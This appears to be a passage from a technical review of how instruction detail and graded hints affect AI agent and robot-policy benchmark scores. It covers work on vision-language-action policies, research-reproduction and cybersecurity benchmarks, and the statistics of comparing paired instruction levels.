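| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% / 83.2% | 98.4% / 98.2% | 94.5% / 85.0% | 97.9% / 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% / 68.2% | 98.2% / 56.6% | 92.4% / 71.6% | 98.0% / 10.2% |
| π0 | 96.8% / 28.0% | 98.8% / 26.8% | 85.2% / 15.6% | 95.8% / 3.4% |

Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed the object tasks almost perfectly. But all ten goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't show which one the user wants. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored 10% on the goal tasks, the same as a policy that always did the same task.

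*SGMR* (2026), published in November, separates these two situations more carefully. It divides 40 LIBERO tasks into 28 where the scene identifies the task and 12 where only the instruction does, then rewrites the instructions in several ways. These are the results for its π0.5 baseline:

| Instruction | Scene identifies the task | Only the instruction does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2% | 98.3% |
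| Synonyms | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| Objects described indirectly | 83.9% | 58.2% |
| Chinese, Spanish or French | 73.0% | 22.8% |
| Blank | 69.0% | 16.7% |

In the first column, the policy does almost as well with no instruction as with instructions in foreign languages, so its fairly good results there don't show that it understands them. In the second column, where it has to understand the words, its success drops to 22.8%, which is close to what it could get by guessing. The 12 tasks share two scenes, so a policy that always did the same task in each scene would pass two of the 12, or 16.7%. Across all six policies tested, success with a blank instruction was 14% to 19% on these tasks and 44% to 69% on the others.

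A blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input for a policy trained with text, which could cause some of the failures. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a policy without any instructions. That policy succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 kitchen tasks, about three percentage points less than the same model trained with instructions (47.8%).

### Swapped instructions

Swapping the instruction is a stronger test because the words then conflict with a familiar scene, requesting a different object or task that is also possible there. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of runs and the old one, which was not requested, in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of runs and the old one in 78.6%.

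Fang and colleagues tested whether the policies failed the new tasks because they lacked the skill to do them. When the researchers removed the familiar object from the scene on one group of tasks, average success on the same new instructions doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%. The object's presence therefore accounted for a good part of the failure.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, repeated the swap on real robots. The policy π0.5 completed the task with the requested object in 5.8% of trials and with the original object in 74.2%. For another policy, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

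The policies still responded to the wording to some extent. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success on the LIBERO goal tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang and colleagues could also identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal activity with a simple classifier, even though the robot reached for the old one, so the information was present but had too little influence on the movement.

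Fang and colleagues tried to increase that influence without retraining the main policy. They calculate one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

*a* = *a*(without) + *ω* × [*a*(with) − *a*(without)]

A value of *ω* above 1 gives the instruction more weight than the policy normally would. When a separate policy trained only on images supplied the action without language, π0.5's success on swapped instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, though the robot still did the old task more often than the new one.

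These controls also matter when comparing instruction levels. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested whether robots could pick things up with a grip suited to the purpose. It compared requests such as "pick up the hot pan" with a plainer version, "pick up the pan", and a more specific one that mentions the handle. The level of detail made little difference to success, and no policy exceeded 30% on the standard task. Without a control, a small gap like this could be mistaken for an ability to work without directions, when the robot may hardly be using them.

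### Why the curve may not apply to general agents

Huang and colleagues chose a small grid world with discrete actions to keep clumsy gripping from obscuring the effect of the wording, so their results may not hold for real robots. Their instructor also has perfect information about the simulated house and updates the instruction throughout the run, whereas an office agent usually gets one message at the start. Calculating width requires a list of the world's features and an optimal plan, which aren't available for most real requests.

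The biggest difference is that the robot policies were trained on demonstrations of these particular tasks, so they could have learned which action goes with which scene. A general language model working in an unfamiliar app or a company's files hasn't learned such pairings, though it may have other habits from its training data.

VagueBench, published in November 2026, tests general models in a simulated home. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, took instructions from the ALFRED household benchmark and removed details that they considered non-essential. "Heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread", for example. Three reviewers had to agree that each of the 1,303 short versions kept the meaning of the original. The researchers tested four models, and two workflows that organise how a model plans and acts:

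| System | Original instruction | Shortened instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 28.4% |
| ProgPrompt workflow | 40.8% | 35.2% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% | 29.9% |
| ReAct workflow | 31.0% | 25.9% |

All six did worse, by 8.0 points on average, or about a fifth of their success. The loss grew from 11.8% when the instruction had one kind of omission to 40.0% when it had four or more, with no sign of a recovery as more detail disappeared. This is only indirect evidence against a U-shaped curve for general models, because VagueBench counts types of missing information and doesn't measure width.

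VagueBench also removes details other than steps. For example, "Place the cup on the counter next to the microwave" becomes "place the cup next to the microwave", which omits the surface. Removing exact quantities lowered success by 24 points, compared with 14 points for leaving out where to fetch an object. If the grader still checks the original details, part of the drop comes from requirements missing from the instructions, despite the reviewers' approval.

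Larger models lost a bigger share of their success when given short instructions. The success rate of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 26.2% to 23.3%, while that of the 72-billion-parameter version fell from 43.5% to 28.4%. Qu and colleagues infer that larger models rely more on incidental detail. The larger version still did better than the smaller one with short instructions.

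The effect also appeared on a real robot arm controlled by the 72-billion-parameter model. Over 270 trials, success fell from 77.8% with full instructions to 45.9% with short ones. Success fell less in simulation, and Qu and colleagues suggest that camera noise and imprecise movements make it harder for a real robot to recover from a vague request.

In simulation, the researchers also added a general rule to the prompt, telling the model to concentrate on the target object and its final state and not to assume details missing from the instruction. With this rule, the 72-billion-parameter model's relative loss shrank from 34.7% to 11.3%, but its success rate with the original instructions fell from 43.5% to 40.0%, probably because the rule also discouraged it from using helpful details.

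## Graded hints in tests of research and cybersecurity ability

An agent given only the goal of a very hard task, such as reproducing a scientific result or breaking into a test network, may fail every time. A score of zero doesn't show whether the agent nearly finished or never got started. The true success rate also remains uncertain, since 20 failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. Researchers therefore repeat such tasks with hints that reveal part of the solution and look at how much each hint helps.

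Suppose a task has two parts, finding a problem and then acting on it. Then:

success without hints = chance of finding it × chance of succeeding once it is found

When a hint identifies the problem, the agent only has to complete the rest of the task. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time without the hint and 50% with it, it finds the problem by itself about 20% of the time (10/50). This calculation assumes that the hint replaces only the search and doesn't confuse the agent.

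### Reproducing a published paper

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, using the original code and data. A typical question asks for a model's accuracy after ten rounds of training. The agent must answer every question about a paper correctly to pass. The questions stay the same at all three levels, but the starting materials differ:

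- Easy: the agent gets the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers.
- Medium: the agent gets a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for rebuilding the software environment, and instructions for using it.
- Hard: the agent gets the project's README file but no Dockerfile, so it has to install the software and work out the right command.

These are the results on the 45 test papers:

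| Agent and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

With GPT-4o, CORE-Agent's score fell by only two percentage points when it had to run the code itself, but by another 36 at the Hard level, where it also had to set up the software. Agents at that level often tried to install the same library repeatedly. At the Easy level, CORE-Agent answered 88% of the questions about text but only 59% of those about figures.

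Siegel and colleagues also added different advice to CORE-Agent's prompt at each level, such as installing the required software before running any code, so the task instructions may not fully explain the differences in its scores. But AutoGPT, which had no such advice, also did much worse at the Hard level.

The Hard level is no longer difficult for the best agents. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found 15 faulty tasks in it and 20 that allowed shortcuts. On their corrected set of 39 tasks, CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the original papers came from CodeOcean, a platform whose projects tend to be reproducible already, so a perfect score doesn't mean that an agent can get all old research code to run.

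The harness can affect an agent's score more than the hints do. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent. That 44-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-4o's Medium and Hard scores in 2024. GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the original Hard tasks with CORE-Agent, according to the older *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and 84.6% on the corrected tasks with Codex, according to Nadgir and colleagues. The change of tasks accounts for some of this rise, but a low score without hints may still partly reflect a harness that doesn't suit the model.

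### Three ways to describe an improvement

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, varied the form of the hint. Their tasks come from a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of the 19 tasks, the agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

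share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent's code takes 9, the agent recovers half of the improvement. An agent that leaves the code unchanged recovers nothing, and one that slows it down gets a negative score.

The hints explain what the next record-holder changed. One format is pseudocode, an outline of the program in simplified code. Another is a description in ordinary language, and the third is a short paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. The next table gives results with hints, as ranges across five methods of searching for a solution:

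| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini most, and adding the other two hints usually lowered its score. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, but improved substantially with all three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that R1 wrote faulty code when it tried to make the complicated changes in a single hint. Without hints, it often left the code almost unchanged, which did not lower its score. A lower score after a hint can therefore mean that the agent attempted something harder.

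More background didn't necessarily help either. One record relies on a software feature that may have been too new for the models to have seen in training. When the researchers added an article explaining the feature, with examples, o3-mini's recovered share on that task fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

The starting code also helps the agent, because every task begins from a record that people already achieved. Zhao and colleagues removed this help by making o3-mini build on its own earlier code, though it still received all three hints. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. A benchmark that resets the agent to correct code at each stage may greatly overestimate how far it could get alone.

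### Directions for working with data

Hints can also make a finished analysis more reliable. In *ProCARE*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a system that analyses hospital records. They wrote 12 research questions about 1,295 liver cancer patients and gave the system each question at three levels of detail. For one question, the goal-only prompt asks for an analysis of recurrence after surgery. The goal-plus-approach prompt adds that the system should count time from the operation and account for the patients' initial risk. The goal-plus-method prompt names the data fields and defines which dates count as a recurrence.

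The evaluators could trace 87% of the factual claims in the system's reports to evidence with the goal alone, 90% with the approach, and 94% with the method. Unsupported claims fell from 9% to 5% and then 3%. Each report made about six or seven claims, so this is a drop from roughly one unsupported claim in every two reports to one in every five.

The improvement doesn't come only from extra directions, because the added detail includes a requirement, the definition of recurrence. The expected behaviour also changes, since either shorter prompt lets the system run the closest feasible analysis and explain its limits, while the longest requires it to stop if the specified data are missing. Each level has only 12 tasks. A claim that the evaluators can trace may still rest on a poor medical analysis.

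Lovin and Wallsten (2025), in *From Simple to Impossible*, found no statistically significant effect of more specific instructions. They asked six models to download broadband data for Iowa from a US government website, 25 times with each version of the instructions. The specific version told the agent to click the "Download" button, and the vague version left that out.

| Model | Exact instruction | Vague instruction |
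|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 80% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 76% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 16% |
| Average | 52% | 46% |

In their statistical model, the estimated loss from vague instructions is 8.6 points. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in five if the wording had no effect (p = 0.214).

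High failure rates may have hidden an effect of vaguer instructions. Two harder tasks, which involved data from several years, had a success rate of zero, but each had only one wording, so they could not have shown a difference in complete success between exact and vague instructions. On the easier task, the two oldest Claude models succeeded only once in 25 runs with exact instructions, so their success rate could hardly fall further. The other four models' average success rate fell from 76% with exact instructions to 60% with vague ones. Choosing those four after seeing the results probably exaggerates the drop, since some may have been lucky with the exact instructions, but the drop is still a good reason not to treat the overall average as evidence of no effect.

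The strict scoring also hides what the agents could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet downloaded the right file in all 50 runs, but usually more than once, which Lovin and Wallsten counted as only a partial success. They also counted some runs as partial successes because the agent opened the file afterwards. Neither instruction prohibited these actions. If partial successes count, the averages rise to about 81% with exact instructions and 87% with vague ones, and most models are close to 100% on both. The experiment therefore had too many failures under strict scoring, and too few under lenient scoring, to show much about the effect of detail in instructions. A better test would use moderately difficult tasks and omit more than one click from the vague instructions.

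### Guidance in cybersecurity tests

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from security competitions in which contestants must obtain a secret piece of text from a deliberately flawed system. Because agents failed most of the tasks, the researchers also divided each one into questions that lead towards the secret. This gives three scores: success without guidance, success on the final question with guidance, and the share of all questions answered correctly.

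| Model | Success without guidance | Success with guidance | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Across the eight models tested, guidance raised average success only from 9.7% to 10.9%. The share of questions answered is more informative. o1-preview solved four tasks both with and without guidance, but it answered nearly half of the questions, which suggests it made progress on many tasks it couldn't finish.

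The differences in success for individual models are weak evidence because one task is worth 2.5 points and the results come from single attempts. Agents could also take 15 actions per task without guidance, but five per question with it. A task with five questions allowed 25 actions, so some gains may have come from the extra actions.

Two later benchmarks supply information directly, adding to it at each level:

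| Level | CyberGym | AgentCyberRange, web applications | AgentCyberRange, internal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code | The application's address | An entry point |
| 1 | A description of the flaw | Which pages have flaws | A map of the network |
| 2 | A record of where the program crashes | The type of each flaw | Specific known flaws and hints |
| 3 | The developers' fix | – | – |

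*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 software projects. The agent must produce an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the fixed one. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks when given only the code and about 9.4% when also given a description of the flaw. Adding the crash record and the fix raised its success much further. AI developers now use CyberGym in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks, including those for Claude, Kimi and GLM models.

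CyberGym's level 0 score understates what an agent can discover. The instruction lets the agent look for any flaw, but the grader gives credit only for one that the developers' fix removed, so an agent that finds a different, genuine flaw fails. Wang and colleagues found 34 previously unknown flaws with these agents, some as a by-product of the benchmark runs and others in separate searches.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., June 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. The best system, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, solved 16.1% of the web tasks without hints and 33.0% with more concrete hints. On the simulated networks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

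Under the two-part calculation above, GPT-5.5 could find the hinted information itself in about 49% of the web tasks it could solve with hints (16.1/33.0), and 68% of the network tasks (31.7/46.3). These figures are rough because the hints may also help with later stages. Even with hints, GPT-5.5 failed two thirds of the web tasks and more than half of the network tasks, so a lack of information wasn't its only problem. Liu and colleagues report that agents also gave inconsistent results from run to run and failed at multi-stage attacks.

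### What a hinted score means for safety decisions

A company deciding whether to release a model might treat success with hints as an early warning. CORE-Bench gives some support for this. In September 2024, the best agent solved most of the tasks when given a Dockerfile but only about a fifth without one. By June 2026, the best agent solved every corrected task without one. But this is a single case, and progress without a Dockerfile might have been just as fast if agents had done badly on the easier levels. Researchers could test the value of the warning by checking whether hinted scores predict later models' unaided scores better than earlier unaided scores do.

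The warning may also apply to the present, because a skilled user could supply the hints. How serious it is depends on who would have that information. Wang and colleagues note that their highest level resembles the situation after developers publish a fix but before everyone installs it, when attackers can study the fix too. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) instead treats level 1 as the most realistic, because levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. The two choices suit different threats, since an attacker could have the fix when targeting someone who hasn't updated their software, but no fix exists for a flaw that is still unknown.

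Other hints are harder to justify as help a user might give. In AgentCyberRange, the hints can identify the pages that have flaws. The benchmark's designers already know which pages these are, but an outsider would have to find them, perhaps after many false leads. A high score with such a hint overstates what the agent could do alone, and probably also what it could do for an ordinary attacker. A user skilled enough to write the hint might not need the agent for the rest of the job.

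An experiment with people can measure how much an agent adds to what a person can already do, which a hinted benchmark score can't. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized trial on reproducing 20 machine learning and social science papers, and found that working with an agent cut the time by more than half. A fifth of the sessions without an agent were unfinished at the three-hour limit, while every session with one finished. A similar trial in cybersecurity would give better evidence about skilled attackers than a hinted score, but would be slower and more expensive.

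Until such evidence exists, developers need scores both with and without hints. The unaided score is the better guide to what an agent might do without human help, if the harness suits the model. To judge the potential for misuse, developers should rely more on the agent's score when it is given information that a plausible attacker could obtain. They should try several forms of that information, because DeepSeek-R1's results on the training tasks show that one badly chosen hint can make a model look weaker than it is.

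Scores with and without hints can also help evaluators decide how soon to test again. Suppose two models never succeed without hints, but with hints one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 5%. If each model's successor learned to find the missing information in a fifth of cases, the first successor would succeed without hints about 12% of the time and the second about 1%.

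## What the gap between levels says about planning and instruction-following

On GraceBench, a simple formula for planning ability gives impossible values for six of the eleven models. The formula is based on the inference that an agent is bad at planning if it succeeds with step-by-step directions but fails when given only the goal. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same inference when they describe GraceBench's paired instructions as "separating planning ambiguity from low-level execution stability".

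### A formula for planning ability

Like the estimates from graded hints, the formula divides a task into two parts. The agent must find a correct plan, which it does with probability *p*, and then carry it out, which it does with probability *e*. Directions supply the plan, so the success rate with directions, *F*, depends only on execution. The success rate with the goal alone, *G*, depends on both:

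*F* = *e*

*G* = *p* × *e*

*G* / *F* = *p*

Dividing the two success rates separates planning from execution better than subtracting them, because the gap in points, *e* × (1 − *p*), shrinks when execution is poor. Suppose two agents both plan correctly half the time, but one executes 90% of its plans and the other 10%. Their gaps are 45 points and 5 points, while the ratio is 0.5 for both.

Aghzal and colleagues used the first half of this argument when they gave web agents expert plans in order to isolate execution. The full formula needs several assumptions:

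- The directions leave nothing to plan.
- The agent follows the directions without losing its place or misreading them.
- It carries out a supplied plan exactly as well as one of its own.
- It never succeeds after starting with a wrong plan.
- The directions add steps but no requirements.

Even if all of these hold, the ratio *G*/*F* can differ from the average of *p*. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of planning one task correctly and a 90% chance of executing it, while both chances are 10% for another task. Then *F* is 50%, *G* is 41% and the ratio is 0.82, although the average of *p* is only 0.5. The ratio gives little weight to tasks that the agent can't execute, so it is a poor measure of planning on the hardest ones.

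### Impossible values on GraceBench

These are the ratios for six of the models, each tested on 169 tasks:

| Model | Successes with directions | Successes with the goal alone | *G* / *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12 | 21 | 1.75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17 | 26 | 1.53 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 28 | 40 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 108 | 108 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87 | 70 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40 | 32 | 0.80 |

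A probability cannot exceed 1, so 1.53 is impossible. Chance could explain any one of these values, since a rough 95% interval for UI-TARS runs from 0.9 to 2.7. But the results for all the models together are also hard to believe. The overall ratio is 1.03, and it would still be about 0.94 at the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval for the difference in success. By this formula, the agents would have planned correctly at least 94% of the time, even though they failed about two thirds of their runs.

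GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio of exactly 1.00 looks more reasonable but is no easier to interpret. The formula implies that it never planned badly and that all 61 of its goal-only failures were due to execution. An agent that plans correctly 90% of the time and follows directions correctly 90% of the time would have the same ratio.

### What the formula leaves out

A more realistic version includes the chance *f* that the agent follows the directions properly, and allows execution to differ between a supplied plan and the agent's own:

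*G* / *F* = (*p* / *f*) × (*e* with own plan / *e* with supplied plan)

If execution is equally good in both cases, an agent with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5. Two success rates can't determine four unknowns, so many combinations of planning and instruction-following ability fit the same scores.

The last part of the equation matters because agents may execute some plans better than others. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) had one model write a plan for a web task and another carry it out. They used 158 tasks that five models had failed in all 25 attempts without a separate plan, and ran each combination of planner and executor five times. The table shows success rates, calculated from their results, for plans written as a list of subgoals.

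| Model carrying out the plan | GPT-4.1 mini's plans | Qwen2.5-VL-72B's plans | Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Zambrano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 mini is better at planning and Gemini at execution. That fits the bottom row, but Gemini's plans worked best when GPT-4.1 mini carried them out. Qwen did best with its own plans, and Gemini did worst with its own. Each cell has only 8 to 40 successful runs, but if these differences are real, the quality of a plan depends partly on which model carries it out.

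The format of the plan may also matter. When GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and followed the plan, it succeeded 2.1% of the time with a list of subgoals and 3.8% of the time with a narrative plan. The model wrote each version separately, so the content may have differed too.

In the 426 cases where a model completed a GraceBench task with each of the two instructions, the goal-only run covered 5.9 points less of the required path on average. Some agents evidently reached the target by their own routes, which may have avoided screens they handle badly.

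The ratio falls when the directions include requirements that the short instruction leaves out. For example, if only the directions give the alarm time, a perfect planner choosing between three equally plausible times will have a ratio of about 0.33. The large drop in success on FDE-Gym when the rules are removed from the instruction therefore can't be read as a loss of planning ability.

The boundary between planning and execution is also partly a matter of convention. Aghzal and colleagues found that when a model broke down an expert's step that the agent couldn't carry out, the smaller steps were executable in 68% of cases for plans in ordinary language and 73% for plans in a formal planning language. Whether the original failure counts as poor execution or missing planning therefore depends on how detailed the plan's steps are expected to be.

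The ratio is also hard to interpret when scores are very low or very high. UI-TARS scores so low that one more success with directions would reduce its ratio from 1.53 to 1.44, while the same change would barely affect GPT-5.6 Sol's. When tasks are so easy that an agent nearly always succeeds, its ratio will be near 1 even if it would struggle to plan harder ones.

### Comparing the same task under both instructions

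GraceBench ran every model on every task with both instructions, which gives 1,859 matched pairs. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing for comparing models, and the same method works for comparing instructions.

| | Succeeded with directions | Failed with directions |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with the goal alone | 426 | 229 |
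| Failed with the goal alone | 213 | 991 |

The 426 double successes and 991 double failures don't affect the difference. It comes only from the 442 pairs in which one instruction worked and the other didn't:

(229 − 213) / 1,859 = 0.0086, or 0.9 percentage points in favour of the goal alone

If the instruction made no difference, each of those 442 pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the split is from even:

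(229 − 213)² / (229 + 213) = 256 / 442 = 0.58

A value at least this large would occur about 45% of the time by chance, so there is no evidence that either instruction was better on average.

Individual models can show real effects even when the average is near zero. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 17 fewer successes with the goal alone. If about 40 of its 169 pairs gave different results, as they did on average across the models, the probability of a net loss of 17 by chance would be about 0.007. This suggests a real effect, but it was the largest change among eleven models, and a common correction for selecting the largest would require a probability below 0.0045. The overall difference rises from 0.9 to 2.0 points without DeepSeek and falls to 0.2 without GUI-Owl.

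### Why tasks have to be resampled whole

McNemar's test treats the 1,859 pairs as independent, but each task appears eleven times, once for each model. If the directions for one task contain a confusing step, several models may fail because of it, and those failures would not be independent.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by resampling tasks. They draw 169 tasks at random from the original 169, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all eleven pairs for each task drawn and calculate the difference in success. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences runs from −1.9 to +3.7 points. Treating the pairs as independent gives a narrower interval, from −1.4 to +3.1.

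A formula can make the same kind of correction. If *d* is the difference for one pair (1, 0 or −1), *D* is the average difference and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error is:

SE = (1/*n*) × √[sum over tasks of (sum over models of (*d* − *D*))²]

Adding the models' results before squaring the total accounts for mistakes the models share. If a confusing step changes all eleven results in the same direction, and *D* is close to zero, that task contributes about 11² = 121 to the sum. It would contribute only 11 if the results were treated as independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) expresses this correction as an extra term for the covariance within each group.

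The same rule applies to reworded questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because a model's answers to several paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

### Telling a real change from a lucky run

GraceBench has only one run for each model, task and instruction, so nobody knows how many of the 442 mixed pairs were due to the wording rather than chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success under either instruction will produce a mixed pair half the time.

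Setting a model's temperature to 0, which should make it choose its most likely output every time, doesn't eliminate variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. Using temperature 0 can also change the ability being measured. In one harness, one model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

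One of their agents had an average success rate of 34.4%, almost the same as the average on GraceBench with directions. Over five runs with identical instructions, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. More than a third of the tasks therefore had both successes and failures with no change in wording. Two runs would reveal fewer such tasks than five, but run-to-run variation could plausibly account for much of the 24% of GraceBench pairs that were mixed.

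Other benchmarks show the same instability. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that in 42% of set-ups, repeating a run changed whether the agent finished. They conclude that a reliable comparison needs about five runs.

For one model, the uncertainty in a level gap has two sources:

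variance of the gap = (*T* + 2*R* / *r*) / *n*

Here *T* is how much the true effect of the wording varies between tasks, *R* is the variance between runs of the same task, *r* is the number of runs with each instruction and *n* is the number of tasks. Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs reduces only the second. With 169 tasks, one run per instruction and GraceBench's average share of mixed pairs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 10.5 points, which is larger than the change observed for any model on GraceBench.

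### Varying steps and requirements separately

Instead of removing steps and requirements together, a better design varies them separately and tests all four combinations. The following numbers are invented, with agent A's success rate first and agent B's second:

| | All requirements stated | One requirement withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Steps supplied | 80% / 80% | 75% / 30% |
| Steps left out | 50% / 75% | 45% / 45% |

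Both agents score 80% with the fullest instructions and 45% with the shortest, so a benchmark with only those two levels would show no difference between them. The other two combinations reveal opposite weaknesses. Removing only the steps lowers Agent A's score by 30 points and Agent B's by 5, while removing only a requirement lowers Agent A's by 5 and Agent B's by 50. Agent A also loses 30 points without the steps when a requirement is already missing.

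Agent B also does better without steps when a requirement is missing. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of removing the steps:

(45 − 30) − (75 − 80) = 20 points

A possible reason is that an agent given a list of buttons to press doesn't look for missing information, whereas one that has to work out the steps itself opens the calendar and sees the early train. Yang and colleagues suggested something similar to explain why vague requests did so little harm on FDE-Gym. No single number describes how leaving out the steps affects agent B's success.

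The steps must not reveal the withheld requirement. For example, "choose the hour" is acceptable, but "set the time to 6:00" supplies the missing fact. The agent also needs some way to obtain that fact, either from the environment or by asking. All four versions need the same grader.

Wiedmann and colleagues show that a large experiment of this kind is feasible. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate galaxies' redshifts from images. The researchers tested every combination of four levels of information and different settings for reasoning, self-checking, time and model size, running each of the 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. Information had the largest effect, and extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model. But their levels, which range from the name of the right specialist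 model to a complete recipe, add facts and steps together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Researchers could help separate planning from instruction-following by adding a condition that supplies the steps one at a time, so that the agent can't lose its place. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time in this condition, 40% with the full list and 45% with only the goal (again, invented numbers). If single steps measure pure execution, the agent follows a full list correctly 80% of the time (40/50) and plans correctly 90% of the time (45/50). The simple formula would have given 1.13 (45/40). This still assumes that supplying steps one at a time doesn't itself lower success, and Schabert and Peters found that it can when a procedure branches.

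### Scoring the plan itself

Another approach is to ask for a plan and grade it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4,209 cases in 22 subject areas. In the main test, a model receives a request and a list of tools, then writes a complete plan without carrying it out. An AI judge decides whether the plan is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 and looks for six kinds of error, such as broken constraints, faulty logic and invented facts. The judge rated 74.5% of GPT-5's plans correct, compared with 19.5% of GPT-4o's.

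Sun and colleagues argue that an agent with good plans and poor results probably has a problem with execution. Scoring the plans directly avoids inferring planning ability from a ratio, but the score depends heavily on when the model has to plan. On 300 matched cases, the 12 models averaged 42.3% when they had to write the whole plan in advance and 76.1% when they only had to choose the next action after seeing earlier results. Every model did better when choosing only the next action, by 7 points for GPT-5 and 53 points for Qwen3-VL-30B.

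Phone agents usually see a new screen after every action, so being unable to write a whole plan in advance may not hurt them much. The comparison also suggests that a wrong initial plan doesn't always lead to failure.

Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans produce better results by having Gemini 3 Pro criticise a model's plan, letting the model revise it and then running both versions. On 200 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but its average reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Plan quality seems to affect success, but much less than one might expect from the judge's scores. Some of the improvement may also come from the stronger model's advice.

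*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) avoids AI judges by running the plans in a simple grid world. The model receives the complete map, the rules and the effect of every action as text. In the Predict test, it has to work out where a given sequence of actions will end. In the Plan test, it has to write a sequence that reaches a target.

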